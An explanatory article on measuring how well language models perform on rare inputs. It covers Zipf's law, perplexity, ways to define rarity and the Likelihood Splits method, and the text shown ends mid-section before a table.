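# Testing AI language models for robustness on long-tail inputs

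## What a long-tail robustness test is meant to show

A long-tail robustness test is meant to support the claim that an AI language model still performs well on unusual inputs. Much of what people type into chat assistants, search tools and coding tools built on these models belongs to a few familiar kinds of request, known as the head. The rest, known as the long tail, belongs to many kinds that are each rare but together common.

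In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) hold that to process language reliably, a system must generalize from the common utterances in its training data to the rare ones it will meet in use. No training set is large enough to contain every rare input, so a model cannot rely on recall alone. Ordinary tests tend to miss failures on rare inputs because the usual ways of collecting test questions over-sample common ones. Some question-answering datasets, for instance, draw only on popular web pages or frequent user queries. A model can score well on such a dataset while its behaviour on rare inputs stays almost unexamined.

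An input is rare only relative to a population of inputs, such as a training corpus or the queries of one product's users. Identifying rare inputs also requires a rarity measure, which is a rule for determining how rare each input is.

### The tail in word frequencies

Words are the easiest place to see a long tail, because anyone can count them. Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is the observation that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank:

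$$f(r) \approx \frac{C}{r}$$

Zipf's law predicts that the second most common word in a text will appear half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. In the Brown Corpus, which contains slightly over a million words of American English, "the" appears 69,971 times. The second word, "of", should then appear about 34,990 times and the third, "and", about 23,320 times. They actually appear 36,411 and 28,852 times, so the fit is loose, and real texts tend to depart from the law at both ends of the ranking.

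Suppose a language has 100,000 words whose frequencies follow the law exactly. Their shares must add up to one, so $C$ is 1 divided by (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000), or about 1/12.09. The most common word then makes up 8.3% of running text, and the hundred most common make up 43%. The word at rank 10,000 appears about once in 121,000 words, and the 90,000 rarer words together make up 19% of the text. If a ten-word question were ten independent draws from this vocabulary, it would contain at least one of those 90,000 words 88% of the time, so the tail matters even to a developer who cares only about everyday use. The true figure would probably be lower because real words cluster by subject.

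### Where the term comes from

Statisticians use "long-tailed" more narrowly, as a property of the whole distribution of some quantity. Write $\bar F(x)$ for the probability that the quantity exceeds $x$. By the definition in *Two-node queueing network with a heavy-tailed random input* (2013), the distribution is long-tailed if $\bar F(x)$ never reaches zero and

$$\frac{\bar F(x+1)}{\bar F(x)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

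If a long-tailed quantity exceeds a very high level, it will almost certainly exceed it by at least one unit. A quantity whose probability of exceeding $x$ is $\bar F(x) = 1/x$ for large $x$ is long-tailed, because the ratio $\bar F(x+1)/\bar F(x)$ is $x/(x+1)$, which approaches one as $x$ grows. An exponential quantity is not long-tailed, because this ratio stays at the same value below one however large $x$ becomes. Heavy-tailed distributions are those whose tails shrink more slowly than exponentially. Long-tailed distributions are a subclass of these, and *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) includes an example of a heavy-tailed distribution that is not long-tailed.

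In machine learning, "the tail" means a set of rare items. This is closer to the retail sense that Chris Anderson popularized in *Wired* in 2004, where the tail is the vast number of titles that each sell a few copies, than to the statistical definition, which doesn't single out rare items. In a statistician's distribution of word counts, the extreme values belong to very common words such as "the" and "of", while a tester is interested in the rare ones.

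The term reached machine-learning safety partly through self-driving cars. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) raised the worry that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises would defeat a development process in which engineers drive, wait for a failure and fix it. In an invented example, ten kinds of surprise each occur once in 100,000 miles, so a car meets one every 10,000 miles and each fix removes a tenth of the problem. If there were instead a million kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles, the car would still meet one every 10,000 miles, but each fix would remove only a millionth of the problem.

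In his 2019 MIT lecture *Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges*, Anguelov described rare situations from Waymo, the self-driving company where he led the research team, including a cyclist carrying a stop sign and people dressed as dinosaurs. He pointed out that most recorded driving consists of common scenarios, so additional data is less useful unless engineers select it carefully.

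Two years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea beyond driving and cited Anguelov's lecture. Its main example is again the stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. A driver should ignore a stop sign that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A shorter account of the same agenda, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), listed robustness to long tails as a separate research problem.

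These writers also cared about the tail because rare events can do serious damage, even if they make up a small share of all inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2010 Flash Crash, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as examples. Rare driving scenarios matter for the same reason, since a mistake in one can kill someone. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for long-tail scenarios. Automated rules kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of those. By this count, even the whole tail was only 0.03% of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

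How rare a case must be to count as long-tail varies even within driving. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, built a set of a thousand long-tail scenarios that includes night driving and bad weather, which surely account for more than one mile in 3,000 on most roads. For language models, the combined share of rare inputs is usually a stronger reason for testing than the stakes, though a rare question about medicines can have high stakes too.

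### Robustness, log-likelihood and perplexity

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance when its inputs change in some specified way. In a tail test the change is from common inputs to rare ones, so the quantity of interest is a gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on common inputs} - \text{accuracy on rare inputs}$$

A long-tail robustness test compares a model's scores on common and rare inputs, which ideally differ only in rarity. Developers need to know both the scores and the gap between them, because a model with a small gap can still be mediocre. A model that scores 60% on common inputs and 59% on rare ones is more robust than one that scores 95% and 80%, but it does worse on both sets.

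To sort inputs into common and rare, researchers often turn to a language model. Such a model reads a text one token (a word or word-fragment) at a time and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a text of $n$ tokens is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\log p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A lower value means a less expected text. Perplexity takes the average per token, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm, so that a higher value means a less expected text:

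$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Take the four tokens "Take it with food", with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Take | it | with | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Natural logarithm | −3.00 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −1.83 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.0016 and the logarithms add up to −6.44, which is the log-likelihood. The perplexity is $e^{6.44/4}$, or 5, so the model's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equivalent to a choice among five equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead "sherbet", with a probability of 0.0001, the log-likelihood falls to −13.82 and the perplexity rises to 31.6.

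Length affects log-likelihood and perplexity differently. A text of eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, also has a perplexity of 5, but its log-likelihood is −12.88, about twice as far below zero as that of "Take it with food". Godbole and Jia ranked their examples by total log-likelihood under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Long questions get low log-likelihoods just because they are long, so Godbole and Jia also made a version that ranks each question only against others of similar length. They considered perplexity too, but found that it overcorrected for length and pushed short examples into the test set.

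One possible reason is that a single odd word raises perplexity much more in a short text than in a long one. Replacing "food" with "sherbet" raised the perplexity of a four-token text from 5 to 31.6. The same drop in one token's probability would raise the perplexity of a twenty-token text from 5 to only about 7.2.

### Rare wording and rare content

Neither number shows why a text is unexpected. "Take it with sherbet" gives odd advice, while "Imbibe it alongside victuals" gives ordinary advice in odd words. A model could easily assign similar values to both, even though they would test different abilities.

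An input can have rare wording, which is an uncommon way of saying something, or rare content, which is an uncommon subject, fact or request. Either can occur without the other. A question about medicines shows the four combinations of common or rare wording with common or rare content, using ibuprofen as the common drug and nitisinone, which treats a rare inherited disease, as the uncommon one.

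| | Common wording | Rare wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Common content** | Should I take ibuprofen with food? | Is a repast wanted alongside my ibuprofen? |
| **Rare content** | Should I take nitisinone with food? | Is a repast wanted alongside my nitisinone? |

Questions in the same row differ only in wording, and questions in the same column differ only in content. A model that answers the plain ibuprofen question but fails the oddly worded one presumably has the relevant fact but fails to retrieve it when the wording is unusual. The user could get the right answer by asking again in plainer words. If the model fails the plain nitisinone question, rephrasing is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to supply a reference text or have the model decline to answer.

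Accuracy in the bottom-right cell can be lower than the separate effects of rare wording and rare content would predict. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly in the top-left cell, 90% when only the wording is rare, 70% when only the content is rare, and 45% when both are. Rare wording alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and rare content alone by 25, so if the two effects simply added up, accuracy with both would be 65%. The further 20-point drop comes from the combination, perhaps because the model can decode odd phrasing only when the subject is familiar enough to guess from. A test that compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a 50-point drop without identifying its cause.

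Published tests do not always fit into one cell. Godbole and Jia say that they test whether models can process long-tail sentences, not whether models have memorized long-tail knowledge. They cite other researchers' finding that large models answer factual questions more accurately when the facts appear more often in the training text. But they expect one challenge in their own low-likelihood examples to be uncommon entities in familiar kinds of query, which looks like rare content. How much that matters depends on the task. One of their datasets, SPIDER, pairs questions in ordinary language with database queries, so a model mostly has to copy an unfamiliar name into the query, whereas a model answering a question about taking nitisinone has to know something about the drug.

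A rare subject nearly always brings a rare word with it, so separating changes in wording from changes in subject requires a rule. A workable one is that a change belongs to wording if the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. "Acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" are names for one drug, so swapping them changes the wording, and which name is rare depends on whether the population is American or British. Swapping ibuprofen for nitisinone changes the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues' stop sign examples can be divided in much the same way. A tilted sign is an unusual presentation of an instruction that still applies, whereas a sign on a shirt requires a different response.

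### Adversarial tests, new domains and rare outputs

An adversarial tester searches for inputs that make the model fail. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from tail robustness because adversarial inputs are deliberately deceptive, while tail inputs arise by accident, though they think work on the two might eventually merge. In practice, the two kinds of test differ in how they select inputs. If annotators keep only the inputs that fool a model, that model's failure rate on them is 100% by construction, which gives no estimate of how often it will fail for users. A tail test selects inputs for their rarity, whether or not the model gets them right, so the failure rate can be high or low. Godbole and Jia note that adversarial collection also risks concentrating on a narrow set of one model's weaknesses.

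Selecting by likelihood could have a similar fault if it chose examples that were especially difficult for the model that supplied the likelihoods. Godbole and Jia checked this on SPIDER. They used the medium-sized GPT-2 to choose the rare examples, then trained both it and T5-base, another language model, on the task. GPT-2 was 9.3 points less accurate than T5-base on a random division of the data, and 8.8 to 11.4 points less accurate on four versions of the likelihood-based division. The difference changed only modestly, and it shrank in two of the four versions.

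Testing a model on a new domain changes the population its inputs come from. For example, a model trained on patients' questions from a web forum might be tested on doctors' discharge notes, where "nil by mouth" is an everyday phrase. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is later given, and most of the new inputs may be common in their own setting. Godbole and Jia call domain shift an orthogonal axis and study only rare utterances within one domain. They are cautious about new domains because these may require skills that can't be learned from the training data, which makes failures hard to interpret. In practice, tests can mix rare inputs with domain shift. Xu and colleagues' driving dataset includes cities that appear only in its test portion, so a low score could reflect rare events, unfamiliar streets or both.

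Research on rare outputs is about how often a model gives an unusual response, perhaps once in a million replies. The input can be ordinary. For example, a million users might ask whether to take ibuprofen with food, and one of them might get a dangerous answer. Researchers running a long-tail test would count that question as a common input and probably ask it only once.

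## Deciding what counts as rare in language

Counting how often an input has occurred before is a workable measure of rarity for single words but not for sentences, because almost every sentence of any length is new and has a count of zero. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared Reddit posts and scientific papers with the Pile, an older training corpus of 334 billion tokens. The Pile lacked about 5% of the two-token sequences in the newer texts, 98% of the ten-token sequences and, to the nearest percentage point, all of the hundred-token sequences.

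Ten tokens are perhaps seven or eight words, so counting how often whole inputs occur would give most questions of ordinary length the same score, whether they were mundane or bizarre. The long sequences that do recur are often boilerplate. For example, one 64-token passage that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile is the start of a software licence notice, but that frequency doesn't make it a more ordinary thing to type than a question about a sore tooth.

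A tester can measure rarity by counting something that recurs. It might be a word, an entity (a particular thing with a name, such as a drug or a river), a construction (a grammatical pattern such as "Is X wanted alongside Y?") or an intent (what the user is trying to do, such as checking how to take a medicine). The tester can instead use a language model, which assigns a probability even to text that nobody has written before. Whether an input counts as rare can depend on which unit the tester chooses. "Should I take nitisinone with food?" contains a rare entity, but its other five words, its construction and its intent are all common.

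Whether something counts as rare depends as much on the population of texts as on the unit being counted. Korochkina et al. (2024), in *The Children and Young People's Books-Lexicon (CYP-LEX)*, collected the vocabulary of 1,200 books popular with young readers in the United Kingdom. A substantial proportion of the words never occur on British television, so a ten-year-old may have read a word whose television count is zero. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about specialist fields. A fact that is rare on the web as a whole may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science.

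### Counts in the training text

For predicting what a model has learned, the natural population is the text it learned from. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, worked out a way to count facts in it. Take the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with the answer "Florence". An entity linker, which is software that matches each mention of a thing to an entry in a knowledge base, goes through the corpus and records which documents mention Dante and which mention Florence. The count for the question is the number of documents that mention both:

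$$\text{count}(q, a) = |D(e_q) \cap D(e_a)|$$

Here $e_q$ is the main entity in the question, $e_a$ is the entity in the answer, and $D(e)$ is the set of documents that mention $e$. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. For each of 300 questions, Kandpal and colleagues read one document that mentioned both the subject and the answer. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so about 60% of the matches were valid if partial relevance counts.

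A simpler rule is to count only how often the question's subject appears. *RPDR* (2026) defines a long-tail question as one whose subject occurs less often than some threshold. The tester doesn't need to know the answer, but the rule misses obscure facts about famous subjects. Kandpal and colleagues tried counting the question's entity alone and the answer's entity alone. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, which are the questions a long-tail test is meant to cover.

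The full count predicted accuracy well for the models of the time. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about ten thousand were. To check whether rare questions were simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues also looked at human annotators, who were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. However, the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, and pages about rare things tend to be short. Their accuracy shows that the rare questions were easy to understand, but it is little evidence of how easy the facts are to know.

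Kandpal and colleagues got more convincing evidence from a retraining experiment. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from a training corpus, which removed about 30% of it, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the original model had already got most of them wrong.

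Developers rarely publish the training text of commercial models, so a tester usually has to count in some other corpus. Those counts can still be a good guide to what is rare, at least for facts. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same questions by their counts in five corpora, the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97. Open text is also easy to search now. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of it, including the Pile and three web crawls from 2025. Counting a very short string takes under half a second, and counting one of a thousand characters takes up to 25 seconds.

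Counting how often a name appears can give the wrong count for the entity it refers to. It misses mentions under other names. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that searching by entity finds more passages about less common entities than searching for their standard names. It can also overcount entities that share a name. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, found eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, and a search for "Colorado River" would count the mentions of all eight toward each one.

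Document counts don't depend on how a question is worded. The question of where Dante was born has the same count in archaic English as in modern English, so these counts are useful for testing rare content but not rare wording.

### Word frequency

Psychologists who study reading have long measured the rarity of words on the Zipf scale. The documentation of wordfreq, a popular software library hosted on PyPI, defines a word's Zipf value as

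$$\text{Zipf}(w) = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences of } w \text{ per billion words})$$

On the Zipf scale, a word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and each additional point means the word is ten times as frequent. "The" scores about 7.8 in the Brown Corpus. The University of Nottingham's *Search/Filter words* page, which covers a database of British subtitles, labels words from 1 to 3 low-frequency and words from 4 to 7 high-frequency, but gives no label to words between 3 and 4.

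To score a whole sentence, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, take the geometric mean of its words' frequencies. If $f(x_k)$ is the frequency of the $k$-th of $K$ words, as a share of all words, then

$$\text{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into something simpler, the ordinary average of the words' Zipf values:

$$\log_{10} \text{sfreq}(x) + 9 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Zipf}(x_k)$$

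With invented but plausible values, "Should I take ibuprofen with food?" scores (6.0 + 7.2 + 6.0 + 3.0 + 6.8 + 5.5) / 6, or 5.75.

The measure takes little compute, needs no language model and gives every sentence a score. But it ignores word order, so "Food with ibuprofen take I should?" also scores 5.75. It also can't detect odd combinations of common words, so "Should I take my sofa with food?" would look ordinary. And a word with a frequency of zero makes the whole product zero. Lu and colleagues partly fix this by having the tested model continue the stories in a dataset, then adding the word counts from its output to the original counts.

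The reference lists are also going out of date. 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* reported that wordfreq is no longer updated by its creator, who said nobody has reliable information about how humans have used language since 2021. A drug name or slang term that has become common since then will still look rare.

Lu and colleagues used their measure to choose between rewordings of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, solved 71.5% of the problems in their most frequent wording and 63.6% in their least frequent one. But the instructions for producing the rewordings included using "less common, more complex words" in some and simpler words in others, so complexity may explain some of the eight-point gap.

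### Likelihood under a language model

A language model can score any sentence as a whole, including its word order. Its scores are also related to counts. Merrill and colleagues found that models predict the end of a sequence more easily if the sequence occurs more often in their training text.

But a low likelihood can reflect either rare content or rare wording. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set this out formally. They write the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ it might express, with $g$ recording whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically:

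$$P(s) = \sum_{m, g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

A tester who collected low-likelihood sentences would get a mixture of unusual subjects, unusual phrasing and plain errors, because a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as how it says it. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store", although both are good English, because people talk about Cordelias less often than about men in general. What a sentence says can even affect its probability more than a grammatical mistake does. GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly talk about one moon.

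Hu and colleagues were interested in grammar, and for simplicity they count the choice of wording as part of the message. A tail tester needs to separate the two. For a sentence with only one plausible meaning, the log-likelihood splits roughly into two terms:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(\text{meaning}) + \log P(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The two ibuprofen questions have the same meaning, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels the first term, and the difference reflects only how unusual the wording is. This is a rough estimate, since few paraphrases match exactly in meaning and the model's probabilities only estimate how people write. But it is probably the best available measure of rare wording separate from rare meaning. It needs a plain version of each question for comparison, which a tester drawing inputs straight from user logs won't have.

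Perplexity also depends on how a text is divided into tokens. Badhe and colleagues note that the software that does this tends to break rare names into several pieces. Suppose a model gives "nitisinone" a total log-probability of −12, and gives the other six tokens in "Should I take nitisinone with food?" (counting the question mark) another −12. The question is equally improbable however the name is divided, but its perplexity changes. If the name is one token, the question has seven tokens and a perplexity of $e^{24/7}$, or about 31. If the name breaks into four pieces, the question has ten tokens and a perplexity of $e^{24/10}$, or about 11.

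### Popularity and user traffic

Most datasets of rare facts use the subject's popularity on Wikipedia as a proxy for rarity. Of ten datasets that Braslavski and colleagues compare, five use page views, including their own, which covers rivers, natural disasters and car models. They sort each kind by views and divide the list into a head, a middle (which they call the torso) and a tail, each with a third of the total views. The head contains only 81 of 40,914 rivers (0.2%) and 267 of 7,347 car models (3.6%).

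*TailNLG* (2026) notes that researchers have no accepted definition of a long-tail entity. It counts the statements that the knowledge base Wikidata holds about each entity and defines the head as the top 20% of entities, which account for about 80% of the statements. A river ranked 1,000th by both measures would be in the head under this rule but not under Braslavski and colleagues' rule. The size of a reported gap between head and tail therefore depends partly on where researchers draw the line.

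What counts as rare also depends on the choice of proxy. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between English and Chinese page views for rivers and cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. A flood that is obscure to English readers may be well known to Chinese readers. They conclude that the proxies are not interchangeable.

Relying on Wikipedia also excludes the far end of the tail. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers, but only 17,783 have an English Wikipedia page that is more than a stub. Braslavski and colleagues sampled from those because they needed a text to check answers against. This excluded about 96% of the listed rivers before any were selected as rare. Many of the excluded entries probably came from a bulk import and would interest nobody, but the remaining rivers are still from the better-documented end of the tail.

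Instead of using an encyclopedia's page views, the developer of a chat product can sort a sample of its own queries into kinds and calculate each kind's share of the total. This is the closest measure of what users actually encounter, but the result depends heavily on how finely the developer sorts the queries. Questions about medicines could be one query in fifty, while questions about the drug nitisinone are one in ten million. Logs also under-represent topics the product already handles badly, because a patient who got useless answers about nitisinone has probably stopped asking.

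A topic's frequency in user queries differs most from its frequency in training data when the topic is a recent event. A storm that struck last week is absent from every existing model's training data, but it may be the most common subject of today's queries.

### Membership of an under-represented category

The easiest approach is to skip counting and choose inputs from a category known to be rare in training text. Badhe and colleagues surveyed the literature on rare knowledge and sorted its categories into four kinds of sparsity.

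| Kind of sparsity | What it covers | A failure they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Languages with little written text online, dialects, mixtures of languages | Models fail on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standard English |
| Cultural | Customs, places and events with little presence online | Models rank American holidays accurately and do worse on those of sub-Saharan Africa and South-East Asia |
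| Domain-specific | Specialist facts and procedures | Open models missed about 60% of rare diseases, even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt |
| Temporal | Events after training ended, and history that people seldom discuss today | Models give outdated or invented answers about recent changes |

The kinds overlap, as in a question about a local court's rules asked in a minority language. Badhe and colleagues hold that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient for something to count as long-tail knowledge. A line from a stranger's old shopping list is extremely rare, but nobody would call a model's ignorance of it a gap in its knowledge.

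Because an input must be infrequent to count as rare, a category label is not enough to identify one. "How much does this cost?" in Swahili is rare in a mostly English corpus, but it is a very ordinary question for a Swahili speaker. A set of such questions would test the model on a language it has seen little of, but would contain hardly anything rare within that language. Anyone who picks inputs by category should therefore also count how often they occur in a specified population.

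### The four medicine questions under each measure

The measures give conflicting results even on four short questions. The table shows scores for the questions from the earlier two-by-two table, which ask "Should I take … with food?" and "Is a repast wanted alongside my …?" about both ibuprofen and nitisinone. The Zipf values are invented (3.0 for "ibuprofen", 2.0 for "repast" and 1.0 for "nitisinone"), and the other entries are expected results, not measurements.

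| Measure | Ibuprofen, plain | Ibuprofen, "repast" | Nitisinone, plain | Nitisinone, "repast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the drug and food | Many | Many | Few | Few |
| Average Zipf value | 5.75 | 5.16 | 5.42 | 4.87 |
| Lowest Zipf value | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-likelihood | Highest | Lower | Lower | Lowest |
| Traffic, sorted by drug | Common | Common | Rare | Rare |
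| Traffic, sorted by intent | Common | Common | Common | Common |
| Category: rare diseases | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |

The document count needed adapting because Kandpal and colleagues discard questions whose answers, like "yes", contain no entity. The table instead counts documents that mention both the drug and food, which would include those that advise taking the drug on an empty stomach.

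Suppose a tester wants the rarer half of these questions. Sorting by average Zipf value selects the two with "repast", which test rare wording, while sorting by document count selects the two about nitisinone, which test rare content. Sorting by the lowest Zipf value instead of the average also selects the nitisinone questions, because an average dilutes a single rare word among common ones. Real frequencies might give a different order, but the tester still couldn't tell from the phrase "rare inputs" which test had been run.

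The plain-worded nitisinone question and the "repast" question about ibuprofen are the hardest to rank against each other. Both have a lower log-likelihood than the plain ibuprofen question, and which of them is lower will vary with the model. Badhe and colleagues' categories don't capture the "repast" question, since an old-fashioned word is neither a dialect nor a specialist fact. This omission is reasonable for a taxonomy of knowledge, but a test built from it will mostly miss rare wording in standard English.

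Developers should choose a measure of rarity that fits the claim they want to make. Document counts or popularity suit a claim about rare content, the difference in log-likelihood between paraphrases suits a claim about rare wording, and traffic data is necessary for a claim about users.

### Whether low confidence builds in the failure

Calling an input rare because the model has low confidence on it assumes what the test is supposed to find out. The model is already likely to do badly on inputs chosen this way, so testers learn nothing about rarity when it does.

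The objection is decisive against one version of the shortcut. Suppose "confidence" means the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, and these estimates are accurate on average. If the tester keeps only questions on which confidence is below 50%, the selection itself guarantees that accuracy on them will be below 50%. A surprising score could only show that the model's estimates were off.

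A model can assign a very low likelihood to an input such as "Is a repast wanted alongside my ibuprofen?" and still answer it correctly, so a test on unlikely inputs could come out either way. The test is still somewhat circular if the tested model supplies the likelihoods, because text that a model predicts badly may well be text that it has also learned badly. The usual reply is that a different model can do the scoring. Godbole and Jia's comparison of GPT-2 with T5 suggests that the problem was mild even for the model that selected the inputs.

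A second model is more useful the less it shares with the first. Models learn from overlapping web text, and Kandpal and colleagues found high correlations between corpora, which suggests that mostly the same facts will be rare in both models' training data. The tester wants to detect that rarity, but both models may also assign low likelihood to garbled text or tangled syntax, and changing the scoring model would not fix that. Document counts and page views don't depend on a model's predictions, so they are a useful check. If the questions with low likelihood also have low counts, rarity is a reasonable explanation for a low score. If their counts are ordinary, something else about the questions is probably causing it.

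### How much rarity still matters for recent models

Kandpal and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. They extrapolated from BLOOM that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had, to do well on rare questions. Later results show that newer models store far more rare facts than this extrapolation suggests, though they still do worse on rare facts than on common ones.

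In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and checked whether it could continue the text correctly or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). To pass, the model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts.

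GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Recall differed much more. When Gemini answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying the two rates gives about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If Gemini had stored the rare facts as reliably as the popular ones, the gap would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

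Letting the model reason before answering helped most with rare facts. Recall of stored rare facts rose by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Testing a model without reasoning will therefore overstate the effect of rarity for most users of a reasoning model. Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, so models may have stored a much smaller share of rarer ones.

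The gap also shows up when models write at length. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small open models to describe each of their rivers, disasters and cars, and had another model check every claim against Wikipedia. The evidence supported 74% of GPT-5's claims about rivers in the head and 50% of its claims about rivers in the tail. The share fell from 88% to 63% for disasters and from 77% to 63% for cars. For Llama-3-8B, one of the small models, it fell from 58% to 25% on rivers.

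Part of this may be an artefact of the checking. Pages about obscure rivers are short, so a true claim is more likely to be marked unsupported. When the checker could also read the results of a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gap for rivers fell from 24 points to 13. This result is inconclusive because most of the change came from lower scores for famous rivers, and the extra pages may have confused the checker, which was a small model. Braslavski and colleagues also compared the river lengths that GPT-5 stated with those in Wikidata. The typical error was 51 km for head rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though tail rivers are generally shorter.

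*Beyond Questions* (2026) found a less uniform pattern. It measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity levels. It scored models on recall, defined as the share of the known facts about an entity that a model produces, and precision, the share of what the model produces that is correct. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% for the least popular entities to 47% for the most popular, while its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Both scores rose with popularity for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9% at every level.

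GPT-5.4 may have made fewer claims about obscure entities, leaving out those it was less confident in. GPT-5 had little chance to do that in Braslavski and colleagues' test, where it made about 27 claims per tail river and 30 per head river. If that is the explanation, the effect of rarity depends on whether the task lets a model omit uncertain claims, and a test that scores only precision could miss that effect.

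These results are all about rare content. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, but both versions were in ordinary English, so neither used rare wording.

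## Selecting rare inputs from existing data

The easiest way to get rare inputs is to rank existing labelled examples by how common they are, then test on the least common ones. Godbole and Jia applied their version of this method, Likelihood Splits, to three datasets. Spider is the database-query task described earlier. In SNLI, a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage.

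### How Likelihood Splits work

GPT-2 scores each example by the total log-likelihood of its text. For Spider, that text is the user's question. For the other two datasets, GPT-2 scores the second sentence given the first, or the question given the passage, because a sentence that is ordinary on its own can be odd as a follow-up.

Godbole and Jia computed the scores in two ways. In the prompted version, they put a short instruction such as "write a database question:" before the text and scored it with unmodified GPT-2. In the fine-tuned version, they first trained GPT-2 further on the dataset so that it could learn what is ordinary there. A model gives inflated scores to text it has trained on, so they divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a copy of GPT-2 trained on the other two.

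The lowest-scoring examples go into the evaluation set and the rest become training data. The evaluation set contained 3.5% of SNLI, 26% of Spider and 40% of BoolQ, so a "rare" BoolQ question could be close to the middle of the ranking.

Godbole and Jia made two adjustments to keep the comparison fair. For SNLI and BoolQ, they ranked the examples for each label separately, because the evaluation set would otherwise fill up with questions whose answer is "no" if those happened to be less likely. For Spider, they swapped examples until every basic element of a database query in the evaluation set also appeared at least once in the training set.

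They then repeated the procedure within bands of similar length. Suppose a dataset has 100 short questions and 100 long ones, and the tester wants the rarest quarter. Ranking all 200 together might select 45 long questions and 5 short ones, whereas ranking each band separately selects 25 of each.

### How much of the Spider gap was due to length

T5-base wrote the correct database query for 78.6% of questions on a random split and 66.0% on the fine-tuned likelihood split. With length controlled, it got 71.3%, which reduced the gap from 12.6 points to 7.3. Length therefore accounted for 5.3 points, though this estimate is approximate because each version has its own training and evaluation sets.

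The share due to length also depends on how the scores were produced. Godbole and Jia repeated the experiment with a larger GPT-2, which gives four versions of the comparison for T5-base:

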